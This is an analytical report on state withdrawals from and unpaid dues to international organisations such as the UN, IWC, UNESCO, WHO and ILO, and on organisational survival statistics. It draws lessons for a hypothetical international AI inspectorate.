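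Their newer dataset covers 387 withdrawals by 127 countries from 1914 to 2022. They judge that about two-thirds of these were attempts to negotiate a change. Around half of the states that left came back, and by some calculations states never carried out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. A threat is therefore often a bargaining move by a government that would rather stay on better terms. But some governments do intend to leave, and other members can't always tell which ones.

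The overall rate understates how often the United States leaves. It has left 18 formal organisations since 1919, according to Good Authority, and belongs to about 90 today. Even if it had belonged to 90 throughout that period, its exit rate would be about 0.19 per cent a year, more than four times the average. In January 2026, Trump ordered it to leave 66 bodies. Only six of them are formal intergovernmental organisations, but the country had never before left more than two such organisations in a year.

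The evidence on whether one state's exit leads others to leave is mixed. The 2019 study found that it does, while the 2026 brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describes most exits as one-offs and says the risk comes mainly from departures by powerful states. Their example is the UN Industrial Development Organization. Britain left in 2012, and by 2017 eight more states had left, including France, Belgium and Denmark. They may have been copying Britain, or all may have had the same complaint.

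Researchers also disagree about whether states are more likely to leave bodies with real authority over them. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that they are, but neither Dijkstra and Ghassim nor von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found a relationship. However, states choose which strong bodies to join, and those that would strongly object to being bound probably never join. So these studies can't establish that a leading AI state would tolerate an inspectorate.

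### Nuclear inspections, whaling votes and postage

The IAEA rests on a trade between the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, and many of those countries, which wanted nuclear technology for electricity and medicine. States that accept the IAEA's technical help with a nuclear project must let it check that they don't use the project for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this trade. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

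The IAEA gained access to nuclear sites in most of the world, but in exchange it had to promote nuclear technology as well as inspect its use. Iraq was a member and accepted inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea left the agency in 1994 in a dispute over inspections. Both governments evidently valued the chance of a bomb more than anything the IAEA could offer or withhold.

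The Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the inspections it imposed on its other members. The United States could therefore pay the largest share of the IAEA's budget and benefit from a large public good while its *B* stayed small. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect the leading AI states, because they have the most to inspect.

States recruited new members to the International Whaling Commission (IWC) for their votes. Whaling nations founded the commission under a 1946 convention to manage their catches, but any country can join, even without a whaling fleet, and each has one vote. By the early 1980s many countries that did not hunt whales had joined, including landlocked Switzerland. Anti-whaling governments and campaigners had encouraged some of them to join.

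In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to halt commercial whaling. The motion needed three-quarters of the votes cast and got 78 per cent. If five of the 25 states in favour had never joined the commission, the motion would have got 74 per cent and failed.

Japan spent the next decades looking for allies of its own. Caribbean, Pacific and African states joined the commission and voted with Japan, and several received Japanese aid. Critics called this vote-buying, which Japan denied. Some of these states depended on fishing and had their own reasons to oppose a ban on hunting at sea. In 2006 Japan's side won a non-binding resolution against the moratorium by 33 votes to 32, but lifting the moratorium would have required three-quarters of the votes.

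Japan gave notice in 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission (IWC), after many failed attempts at negotiation, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. It left in 2019 and can now hunt whales commercially in its own waters, though it still attends the IWC as an observer. The anti-whaling states got a ban that has lasted more than 40 years, and some of the states recruited to join the IWC got aid or goodwill. The IWC gained members and a new purpose but lost much of its influence over whalers. Canada had already left in 1982, and Iceland stayed out from 1992 to 2002.

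In an earlier dispute, in 1959, several whaling states threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed. The Netherlands left but returned in 1962. Members could settle a dispute over quotas by changing them, but a ban left them much less to bargain over.

The US threat to leave the Universal Postal Union worked better than Japan's campaign. The Union, founded in 1874, sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail, including what the sender's postal service pays for delivery abroad. Its rates made it cheap to send small packages from China to the United States, and American sellers complained that they were subsidising Chinese competitors. In October 2018 the Trump administration gave a year's notice of withdrawal because it wanted to set its own rates.

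Leaving would have forced the United States to make new arrangements with postal services all over the world, and other countries risked disruption to mail in a huge market. In September 2019, weeks before the notice ran out, the members agreed that countries receiving large volumes of mail could set their own rates, and that the United States could do so from July 2020. The United States then dropped its plan to leave. China kept access to the American market at a higher price. The Union kept its most important dissatisfied member but gave up part of its common system of rates, and every other member saw that setting a deadline for leaving had worked.

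The postal threat was easier to resolve than most because the demand was specific, the members could meet it by changing a price, and neither side wanted a break. A leading AI state that objected to all inspections, or no longer believed AI was dangerous, would leave much less room for a deal.

### Do institutions matter, or only power?

Realists in international relations might cite the postal case as proof that institutions mostly reflect the power of their members. They think strong states get the rules they want and ignore or leave bodies that get in their way. On this view, the design of an AI body hardly matters, because the United States and China could restrain frontier AI without a secretariat if they wanted to, and no treaty would make them do it if they didn't.

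Koremenos and colleagues think this view is partly true but exaggerated. States control international bodies closely, but they also fight hard over how to design them, which would be wasted effort if design didn't affect results. Old rules can also outlast the balance of power that produced them. Germany and Japan still lack permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of decisions the Allies made in 1944 and 1945, while they were defeating both countries.

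The whaling dispute offers some support to both sides. Japan, one of the world's largest economies, tried for decades to lift the moratorium and failed, which is hard to explain if rules simply follow power. The IWC's rules limited what Japan could do as a member, but it still killed some whales under permits for scientific research, and the rules could not stop it from leaving when it wanted to hunt commercially again.

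The American exits of 2026 fit the realist view better. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that Trump did not leave the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. He mostly left smaller bodies in which the United States had less influence. Founders of an AI body could conclude that they should give the leading AI states more control. Those states would then find membership less burdensome and be more likely to stay, but they could also block an inspection more easily.

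## What happens when a major state stops paying its dues?

The United Nations has more experience of major states not paying their dues than any other organisation. Every three years its General Assembly, in which each of the 193 members has one vote, adopts a scale of assessments that sets the percentage of the regular budget each member owes. The percentages are based on each state's share of world income, with discounts for states with low incomes per head or heavy debts. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States owes 22 per cent, China 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent, according to *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. Peacekeeping has a separate budget of $5.4 billion for the year to June 2026, of which the United States owes 26.15 per cent.

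The UN's main sanction against debtors is Article 19 of its Charter. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two full years. Arrears include debts to both the peacekeeping and regular budgets. The Assembly can let a state keep voting if it cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. A debtor that loses its vote keeps its seat, and a permanent member keeps its veto in the Security Council.

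The two-year limit lets a government withhold almost two years' dues indefinitely without losing its vote. A government that owes $10 million a year can leave $19 million permanently unpaid, as long as it pays every later bill in full. Paying part of the dues each year also delays the sanction. If Congress cut the account that covers such dues by 83 per cent, the American vote would be at risk after three years, according to *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Three years of that shortfall would add up to about two and a half years' dues, which is over the limit.

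### How the Soviet Union kept its vote

The UN sent troops to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 and to the newly independent Congo in 1960, and the General Assembly charged the cost to all members. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force. It argued that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could authorize such operations and decide how to fund them. France also refused to pay for the Congo force.

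The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter obliges all members to share. The judges concluded by nine votes to five that they were, in a July 1962 advisory opinion known as *Certain Expenses*. The Assembly accepted the opinion that December, but the Soviet Union still didn't pay.

When the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet debt had passed the two-year limit. The United States wanted the Assembly to apply Article 19, and Soviet diplomats hinted that their country might leave if it did. To avoid the question, members went almost the whole session without voting and took only decisions that nobody objected to. Albania tried to force a vote in February 1965, and the others overrode it.

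In August 1965, the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that the United States would no longer insist on the sanction. He added that if other members could refuse to pay for activities they opposed, the United States reserved the right to do the same.

The UN had a clear rule, Article 19, and a favourable court opinion, but it was still unwilling to punish a superpower. Most members preferred a Soviet Union that owed money to one that might leave. Moscow eventually agreed to pay because of a change in its own policy, not because of Article 19. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which wanted a stronger UN, promised to clear debts of about $225 million, mostly for peacekeeping.

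### What the United States gained by withholding

Twenty years after Goldberg's speech, the United States used the exception he had claimed. It was then paying 25 per cent of the regular budget, with one vote among 159. In 1985 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum that limited American payments to 20 per cent of the budget until the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions. Ronald Reagan's government was also withholding payments. According to an older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, the American habit of paying some dues up to a year late dates from this period.

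Members with small contributions had no reason to vote away their own power, and the Assembly never adopted weighted voting. As a compromise, it agreed in December 1986 that a committee including the main contributors would settle the outline of each budget by consensus, so that any one of them could hold it up, and that the UN would cut its staff by 15 per cent. This gave the United States something close to a veto over the size of the budget without any change to the Charter. Other large contributors, including the Soviet Union, also wanted a smaller budget, which helped the United States get this agreement.

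The United States went further in the 1990s. The number and cost of peacekeeping missions grew quickly after the Cold War, and in 1994 Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent, when the UN was charging over 30 per cent. By the late 1990s the United States owed well over $1 billion by the UN's count. Its allies were annoyed, and in 1995 Malcolm Rifkind, the British foreign secretary, complained of "representation without taxation". In 1996 the other members voted the United States off the General Assembly's committee of budget experts.

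By 1999 the United States was close to losing its vote in the UN General Assembly. Congress then passed a deal named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, which offered $926 million towards the arrears in three stages, each conditional on UN reforms. In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent and reduced the American share of peacekeeping costs. Other governments had already fixed their budgets for 2001, so the media owner Ted Turner gave about $34 million to cover that year's shortfall.

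Under the Helms-Biden deal, the United States offered money it already owed and in return got a permanent cut of three percentage points in its share of the UN regular budget. That cut is worth about $104 million a year at the 2026 budget level, which the other members now pay instead. *The United States and United Nations Reform* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) suggests that Congress could study the deal as a possible model for today. Other large contributors could study it for the same purpose.

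### The debts of 2025 and 2026

The current crisis started before Donald Trump returned to office. Members' arrears to the regular budget had reached $859 million by the end of 2023, then a record, and the UN began 2024 with $67 million in cash reserves, according to a UN summary of a budget meeting. The Biden administration left office with half of its 2024 dues unpaid. The Trump administration paid nothing in 2025, and by the end of that year members' arrears to the regular budget had reached a new record of $1.57 billion.

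In January 2026, António Guterres warned of financial collapse at the UN and said that cash for regular operations could run out by July. He asked governments to pay in full and on time or to overhaul the UN's financial rules, according to The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says*.

Published figures for the American debt vary widely, mainly because some cover only the regular budget and others include peacekeeping. The table separates them, in billions of dollars.

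| 2026 | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 2.20 | 1.8 | about 4.0 |
| 30 April | 2.04 | 2.25 | 4.28 |
| 30 September | 1.31 | 2.95 | 4.26 |

News reports disagree on whether the $2.2 billion the United States owed in January included its 2026 dues. The Independent's report adds another $767 million for 2026, while the Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* counts the 2026 dues as part of the $2.2 billion. The second account makes much more sense, because the United States can't have owed $2.2 billion in old debts when all members together owed $1.57 billion at the end of December. It also fits the later figures, since the United States paid about $160 million in February and its regular-budget debt was $2.04 billion in April.

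In August the State Department told Congress that it planned to pay $725 million towards the UN's regular budget. The money arrived on 15 September, a few days after $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. Yet the total US debt on 30 September was almost the same as in April. The regular-budget debt had fallen by $725 million, but the peacekeeping debt had risen by about $700 million, probably because the UN had billed members for the peacekeeping year that began in July.

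Washington has withheld some of this money because of stated objections. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports about $153 million in what Washington calls policy-based withholdings, including money for the UN Human Rights Council. The congressional cap on peacekeeping payments also adds to the debt, but only by about $62 million a year at the current budget and rate. The American fiscal year starts in October, which delays payments even when Washington means to pay. Washington also says it owes much less than the UN claims.

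Many states besides the United States pay late. China still owed $428 million of its regular dues at the start of July and paid on 1 September. Human Rights Watch counts dozens of others that pay late or not at all. Still, one or two states owe most of the debt. The United States owed about 90 per cent of the $1.46 billion that members owed the regular budget at the end of September. Two states owed roughly 88 per cent of the $4.1 billion in unpaid peacekeeping dues, according to an Indian diplomat in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). If the second state, after the United States, is China, as seems likely, it owes some $650 million.

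The UN has few ways to cope with such a shortage. It cannot borrow commercially, and staff salaries make up about 70 per cent of its spending. By July it had eliminated more than 3,000 posts, about a fifth of its workforce, and had only enough cash to last until the end of August, according to its controller in The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease ‘Kafkaesque’ cash crisis* (2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in June that the shortage had already "dramatically reduced" peacekeeping, as Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reports.

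### Did the United States pay to keep its vote?

The September payments saved the United States' vote for 2027. UN spokesman Farhan Haq said the country was no longer at risk of losing it under Article 19.

A rough calculation shows how close the United States had come to the limit. Its share of the regular budget for 2025 and 2026 is about $1.6 billion, and its peacekeeping dues for two years total $2.8 billion to $3 billion, which puts the limit between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion. The United States owed about $5.1 billion just before the September payments and $4.26 billion at the end of the month. These figures are approximate because the UN's official count uses exact bills and due dates.

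It is harder to establish whether Washington paid because of Article 19. The State Department gave no public reason when the plan came out. The Straits Times reported that the payment secured the American vote at the Assembly session opening the following week, but that vote was probably safe anyway. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, had said in August that the United States would probably lose its vote in January without further payments.

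American officials gave reform as their reason. In April, Washington circulated a document promising to pay a "significant" part of its dues in 2026 if Guterres changed the pension system and cut more senior posts, among other things. In August, an American official said any payments would depend on the UN continuing to change. The officials may have cared about both the reforms and the vote. They did not publicly tie the payment to Article 19, though the timing is what one would expect if it mattered to them.

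### Returning money that never arrived

Until June 2026, a UN rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, which reduced their next bills. The rule was about 75 years old, and it makes sense when every member pays. If members give the UN $100 million and it spends $95 million, they should get $5 million back.

Suppose instead that the budget is 100 and a member with a 22 per cent share pays nothing. The UN receives 78 and spends it all. Its accounts count the other 22 as unspent, so it has to credit 22 to its members. If next year's budget is also 100, the UN bills its members only 78. The same member again refuses to pay its 22 per cent, now about 17, and the UN receives about 61.

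The UN has now spent 39 less than its budget, so the next year's credits are even larger. Each year's cash is 78 per cent of the previous year's, so it is 100 × 0.78ⁿ in year *n*.

| | Bills, old rule | Cash, old rule | Bills, new rule | Cash, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 78 |
| Year 2 | 78 | 61 | 100 | 78 |
| Year 3 | 61 | 47 | 100 | 78 |
| Year 4 | 47 | 37 | 100 | 78 |

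By the fourth year, the UN has less than half the money it had in the first, though only one member has ever refused to pay. Credits reduce every member's bill, including the non-payer's, so after two years the non-payer owes 39 instead of 44.

The calculation assumes that every other member pays on time, that the UN has no reserves or other income, that the debtor never pays anything, and that the Assembly keeps approving a budget of 100. It also applies each credit in the next year, whereas the UN's credits can take longer to come through. These simplifications affect the speed of the decline, but this cycle did occur at the UN. A credit of $114 million worsened the 2024 shortage, and that year the UN had to draw $250 million from a reserve fund to help pay its staff in September.

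Much larger credits were due under the old rule. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, said it would have returned about $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million for peacekeeping in July 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The two sums for 2027 account for the $1.3 billion that UN officials had cited in their warnings.

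On 30 June the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN no longer gives credits for money it never received. It still returns unspent money that it received in cash for the year in question. It also returns income above budget and money set aside in earlier periods for commitments it later cancelled, according to PassBlue's *We've prevented a crash, says UN controller about the organization's cash woes* (2026). Xinhua says the new method starts in July 2027, but the UN General Assembly's draft resolution (2026) applied it from the July 2026 peacekeeping bills.

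The new rule stops the shortage from growing each year, but as Ramanathan pointed out, only members' payments can replace the missing 22. The change cost little and the budget committee adopted it by consensus, yet Guterres said he had been asking for it for nearly a decade. The founders of an AI body could easily copy the old rule by accident, since it does no harm until a large member stops paying.

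### UNESCO and the World Health Organization

UNESCO lost its largest contributor because US laws from 1990 and 1994 forbid the government to fund any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. UNESCO's members voted to admit Palestine on 31 October 2011, by 107 votes to 14, and the United States stopped paying at once. That cost UNESCO about $80 million a year, or 22 per cent of its dues. The Obama administration asked Congress for permission to resume payments, but Congress did not give it.

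UNESCO froze hiring, cut its programmes and reduced its planned spending for 2012 and 2013 from $653 million to about $465 million. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Turkey and other states gave money to an emergency fund, but most of their gifts were one-offs. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in 2013 and owed about $600 million by the time it left at the end of 2018.

The United States gained very little by withholding its dues. Palestine stayed in UNESCO, and the agency could offer no other concession because the law left American diplomats no room to bargain. The threat of lost funding may have worked better at other UN agencies, since Palestinian leaders held back from seeking full membership of most of them. When the United States returned to UNESCO in 2023, it promised to pay its arrears in instalments. By the time it announced its latest exit, in 2025, UNESCO had found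 other donors, and American money was only about 8 per cent of the agency's total budget.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had much less time to adjust. Trump ordered the American withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States had given about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, most of it voluntary. It left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million.

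The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff. The other members agreed to raise assessed contributions by 20 per cent, and China promised $500 million over five years. Together, these replaced well under half of the lost American funding, while several other rich countries were also cutting their health aid.

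Both agencies survived by doing less. UNESCO's experience suggests that an organisation can gradually replace a large contributor, but doing so took years, and the work UNESCO cancelled in the meantime was lost. An AI inspectorate could hardly wait that long, because the systems it inspected would have changed several times by then.

### Why the threat works better on small debtors

The United States owes the UN's regular budget about $759 million for 2026, while each of the smallest contributors owes about $34,500. The American share is about 22,000 times as large, but every one of these countries has one vote in the General Assembly.

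In January 2022, eight countries lost their votes in the UN General Assembly under Article 19 of the UN Charter because of unpaid dues. Five of them, including Vanuatu and Papua New Guinea, could regain their votes by paying less than $75,000 each. Iran needed to pay about $18 million, and American sanctions had made it hard for the government to move money abroad. South Korea paid the sum out of Iranian funds frozen in its banks, and Iran regained its vote within weeks.

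A state may fail to pay even a small debt. Venezuela lost its vote years ago and still owed $38 million in January 2026. Its economy was in deep trouble, and a sanction doesn't work when a government lacks the money or would rather spend it on something else.

A large state also has less use for its vote than a small one. The Assembly's resolutions are mostly non-binding, and the United States can defend its main interests with its Security Council veto, including over the choice of the next Secretary-General. The Jerusalem Post opinion piece *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?* argued in September that Washington should not pay billions to preserve "a single vote". A small state has few other ways to be heard, and larger states may court it for its vote, as they did in the whaling commission.

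The other members also have more to lose from punishing a large debtor, which might leave in response. The departure of a state that pays $34,500 would barely affect the budget, but if the United States left, the UN would lose any chance of collecting more than a fifth of its regular dues. Governments in Washington and Moscow have both known this, which makes the threat of punishment less believable.

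Even so, the United States paid enough to keep its vote in 1999 and again in 2026. Losing the vote would have been embarrassing, and some officials may have valued it for its own sake. Judging by this record, Article 19 limits how much a large state will owe but doesn't make it pay on time. For the United States that limit is above $4 billion, which amounts to a permanent interest-free loan from the other members.

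### Why withholding can beat leaving

A government that leaves an organisation avoids paying future dues. If it stays and doesn't pay, it keeps the money for now and can also ask for something in return for paying later.

Much of this leverage comes from the way organisations share out their costs. If a member leaves, the others can divide its share among themselves under a new scale, but a member that stays and withholds payment still owes its share. The UN can't simply charge Germany and Japan for the unpaid American dues. They could volunteer extra money, but that would help the United States avoid paying.

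A state that withholds its dues can also continue to take part in budget negotiations. The United States did so in December 2025, after paying nothing for a year, and the General Assembly approved a regular budget about 7 per cent lower than the year before. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, claimed credit for what he called the UN's first "actual real cuts" in modern history. The cuts would probably have been smaller if the United States had paid, though Secretary-General António Guterres had his own plans for savings.

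The United States didn't get everything it asked for. Congress had told the State Department to sign agreements giving American auditors access to the financial data of UN bodies, but the department had not signed any by June 2026. GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* reports that China, whose influence the United States also wanted to reduce, replied that the UN's problem was the unpaid bill of its "largest contributor". Some members of Congress worry that not paying makes it harder to persuade other governments to support American reforms.

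The United States gave up its influence at the WHO before its membership ended. It stopped taking part in negotiations on a pandemic agreement as soon as Trump ordered the withdrawal, so it had no say in the final text. The other members adopted the agreement in May 2025, while the United States was still formally a member. Threatening to leave can be effective, as it was at the Universal Postal Union in 2019, but a state loses most of that leverage once it has left.

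Withholding dues also becomes less effective if it goes on long enough. UNESCO adapted to operating without American money, and a UN that has already cut a fifth of its posts has fewer easy concessions left to offer. Withholding works best when the organisation urgently needs the money and can meet the state's demands without giving up its main purpose.

An AI inspectorate might not be able to separate those two things. In the invented example of 40 states and 50 data centres, state A's dues of $22 million pay for 44 visits a year. State A could withhold the money and offer to pay only in exchange for fewer visits to its own 30 centres. The other members would then have to choose between more inspections overall and more inspections in the country with most of the data centres.

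## Do international organisations die when important members leave?

International organisations die quite often, but seldom because a member has left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that only 7 per cent of deaths followed a withdrawal, and that about 13 per cent of withdrawals preceded a death, sometimes by many years. This is somewhat reassuring for the founders of an AI body, but less so than the percentages suggest, because the findings about important members rest on a handful of deaths and the best-known organisations to survive a major state's departure were already decades old.

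### Counting the dead

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and counted 218 of them, or 39 per cent, as dead by 2015. Members had dissolved 58 of these, and 48 had shown no activity for ten years. But 61 had handed their work to a successor, and another 40 had merged with or joined another organisation. Excluding those 101 leaves 117 deaths, or 21 per cent of the original 561.

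Other researchers don't count an organisation as dead if it was replaced by a successor or merged into another. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, coded replacement and absorption separately from death in a random sample of 150 organisations, balanced by region and subject. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also exclude both. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, studied organisations with at least 50 staff, strong powers such as a court, or half the world's states as members.

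| Study | Organisations | Dead | Share | Successions and mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Death of international organizations* | 561 | 218 | 39% | Count as deaths |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 | 36 | 24% | Separate (25 cases) |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 | 136 | 26% | Excluded |
| Dijkstra and Debre, major organisations only | 153 | 16 | 10% | Excluded |

Whether the League of Nations counts as a death depends on the definition. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats it as a death by succession, and Debre and Dijkstra also count it as dead. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use it as an example of a death in their introduction, but their coding rule should exclude it because their source dataset lists it as replaced by the UN.

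Dijkstra and Debre then checked individual cases and raised the count of dead major organisations from 16 to 21. Two of the 21 look doubtful, because the commission that protects the river Moselle still has a working office in Trier and the European Atomic Energy Community still exists in law. Without those two, the death rate for major organisations is about 12 per cent, still far below the 33 per cent for minor ones.

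A key state's withdrawal appears as the main cause for only one of the 21 organisations, the African and Malagasy Coffee Organisation. Six died when governments rebuilt the international system after the Second World War. Three more declined with the Soviet Union or the British Commonwealth.

An organisation's risk of dying also depends on its age. On Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's broad definition, 47 of the 561 organisations, or roughly one in twelve, died within ten years of their founding. The rest all lasted at least ten years. The risk falls after about 30 years and levels off at around 50.

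### Do large secretariats keep organisations alive?

These researchers mostly use a Cox model, which estimates how a feature of an organisation changes its hazard, the chance that it dies in a given year if it has survived until then. Raising *e* to the power of the feature's coefficient gives a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means double the risk, and 0.5 means half.

Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a 77 to 90 per cent lower risk of death, depending on the version of the model (coefficients of −1.46 to −2.32, or hazard ratios of about 0.23 to 0.10). Wars between members, falling incomes and members' levels of democracy made no significant difference.

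A large and experienced staff may help an international organisation survive. Governments may hesitate to break up such a staff, and officials can broker compromises or find the organisation new work. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's staff persuaded other governments to pledge more.

The data also fit the opposite explanation, that governments hire more people for the organisations they already intend to keep. Suppose there are 100 organisations, of which governments value 60 and neglect 40. Over some period, 5 per cent of the valued ones and 40 per cent of the neglected ones die, whatever the size of their staff. If 40 of the valued organisations and 5 of the neglected ones have large secretariats, 4 of the 45 large organisations die, compared with 15 of the 55 small ones. The large ones die about a third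 as often, even though staff size has no effect on survival in this example.

Debre and Dijkstra leave the question of cause open, and limits in their staff data add to the doubt. They found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. If older literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they coded the organisation as small, so some large organisations that failed may have been misclassified. They also measured staff at the last date available, when a failing organisation might already have shrunk. However, they checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had crossed the 50-person line in either direction.

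A large staff can't save an organisation that its main funder wants to close. Dijkstra and Debre describe the International Refugee Organization, which had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and had helped 1.5 million displaced people in Europe. The United States paid more than half its budget and wanted to close the organisation. It closed in 1952, partly because its work in western Europe was largely done. Refugees elsewhere still needed help, but its camps were in the wrong places and its officials failed to widen its mandate.

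### The weak evidence on flexible treaties

Debre and Dijkstra found no link between how flexible an international organisation's treaty was and whether the organisation died, although many negotiators think flexible treaties last longer. Their single score for flexibility covered clauses on withdrawal, amendment or expiry, loosely worded mandates, and majority voting.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The hazard ratio for the combined score is 1.03, but the published margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.8, so flexibility might cut the risk of death by more than half or nearly triple it. Only about a quarter of the treaties lacked an amendment or withdrawal clause, which left few cases for comparison.

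Majority voting was a partial exception. In one version of the model, its hazard ratio compared with consensus at age *t* is *e* raised to the power 4.96 − 1.93 × ln(*t*). At five years, organisations with majority voting have about six times the risk of dying. The risks are equal at about 13 years, and by 30 years the ratio is 0.2. Perhaps voting lets a majority antagonise members before they have learned to work together, but later helps the organisation avoid deadlock. Only 12 of the 60 organisations with majority voting had died, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

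### What happens after an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested directly whether an announced withdrawal raised an organisation's risk of death in the following year. Their data run from 1909 to 2014, with each year of an organisation's life as one observation. Their models control for region, subject, size, the world wars and other factors, which reduces the sample from 532 organisations to 485.

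| Who announced an exit | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| A founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 | Effectively zero | Not meaningful |

The result for exits by any member is not statistically significant, and the authors conclude that exits in general do not make an organisation's death more likely. The number or share of members leaving at once made no significant difference either. But the estimated range is wide, so the data can't rule out a substantial effect.

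When a founder left, an organisation's risk of dying was about five times the usual level, but that estimate probably rests on only two or three deaths. Founders left 74 times, and an organisation's average chance of dying in any one year was about 0.7 per cent. At that rate, one would expect roughly half a death in the year after those exits, and five times that is fewer than three.

Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost three founding members in 1974 and died in 1985. Its members had long disagreed about its purpose and their relations with France, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think these disagreements led to both the exits and the organisation's death.

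The most surprising result is that exits by powerful members seem to protect organisations, but it is poor evidence that losing a powerful member helps. The coefficient of −37 would mean that such an exit makes death in the following year practically impossible. A Cox model produces a number like this when a group contains no deaths. There were 100 exits by powerful members, so at a death rate of 0.7 per cent a year, one would expect only 0.7 deaths in the following year even if the exits had no effect. The chance of seeing none would be about 50 per cent.

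The longer record is still fairly encouraging. Of 51 organisations that powerful members left, 44 survived and five eventually died. But the study counts a state as powerful if its economy ranked in the top fifth or the top three among an organisation's members. In an organisation with 40 members, the eighth-largest economy would qualify. Losing the United States or China would probably be more serious for an AI body than most of those exits were.

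The findings for founders and powerful members both lose statistical significance when exits are dated from the day they took effect. The paper suggests that the remaining members may have adapted by then.

They also found that organisations were more likely to survive if the departed state later came back. This is partly automatic, since a state can return only to an organisation that still exists. Similarly, exits may look harmless because few governments will bother to formally leave a body that has already stopped working.

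### Replacing a quarter of the budget

The United States gave notice in 1975 that it would leave the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions. Each member state sends representatives of its government, employers and workers. The US government complained that the ILO had become too political, that it judged some countries' labour rights more harshly than others', and that communist governments controlled their supposedly independent worker and employer delegates. The ILO's decision to admit the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer had also angered the US government.

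The United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) in November 1977, and the ILO lost about a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and programmes, and some other members gave extra money. It also began to criticise Soviet-bloc governments more openly over workers' rights. The Carter administration judged that the ILO had changed enough, and the United States returned in February 1980.

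When the United States left, the ILO was 58 years old, had well over 100 members, and could set labour standards without American participation. Its members could also address many American complaints without giving up the organisation's main work. The exit therefore damaged the budget only temporarily and may even have strengthened the organisation.

The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost about a quarter of its budget when the United States left at the end of 1996. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe how it cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised more voluntary funding. UNIDO survived, although the United States didn't come back.

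Australia's exit did serious damage to the International Bauxite Association. Producing countries founded the association in 1974 to coordinate their exports of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which mined about 30 per cent of the world's supply, announced its departure in 1991. The remaining members might have covered Australia's dues, but they could not coordinate its exports. Other important members also left, money ran short, and the association closed later in the decade.

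An AI inspectorate without access to American data centres would be in much the same position as the bauxite association. A body that published scientific reports would be more like the ILO or UNIDO, since other members could pay its staff and much of its work could continue.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 12 organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011, none of which died. But they also describe the International Tin Council, which tried to keep tin prices stable. The United States and Brazil declined to join its renewed agreement in 1982. By 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price, and it closed in 1990. New technology and producers outside the council had also undermined it, so the American departure was at most one cause of its closure.

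### The long death of the League of Nations

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to prevent another, had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it closed in April 1946. The United States never joined. Japan and Germany announced their departures in 1933, and Italy left in 1937. In 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland.

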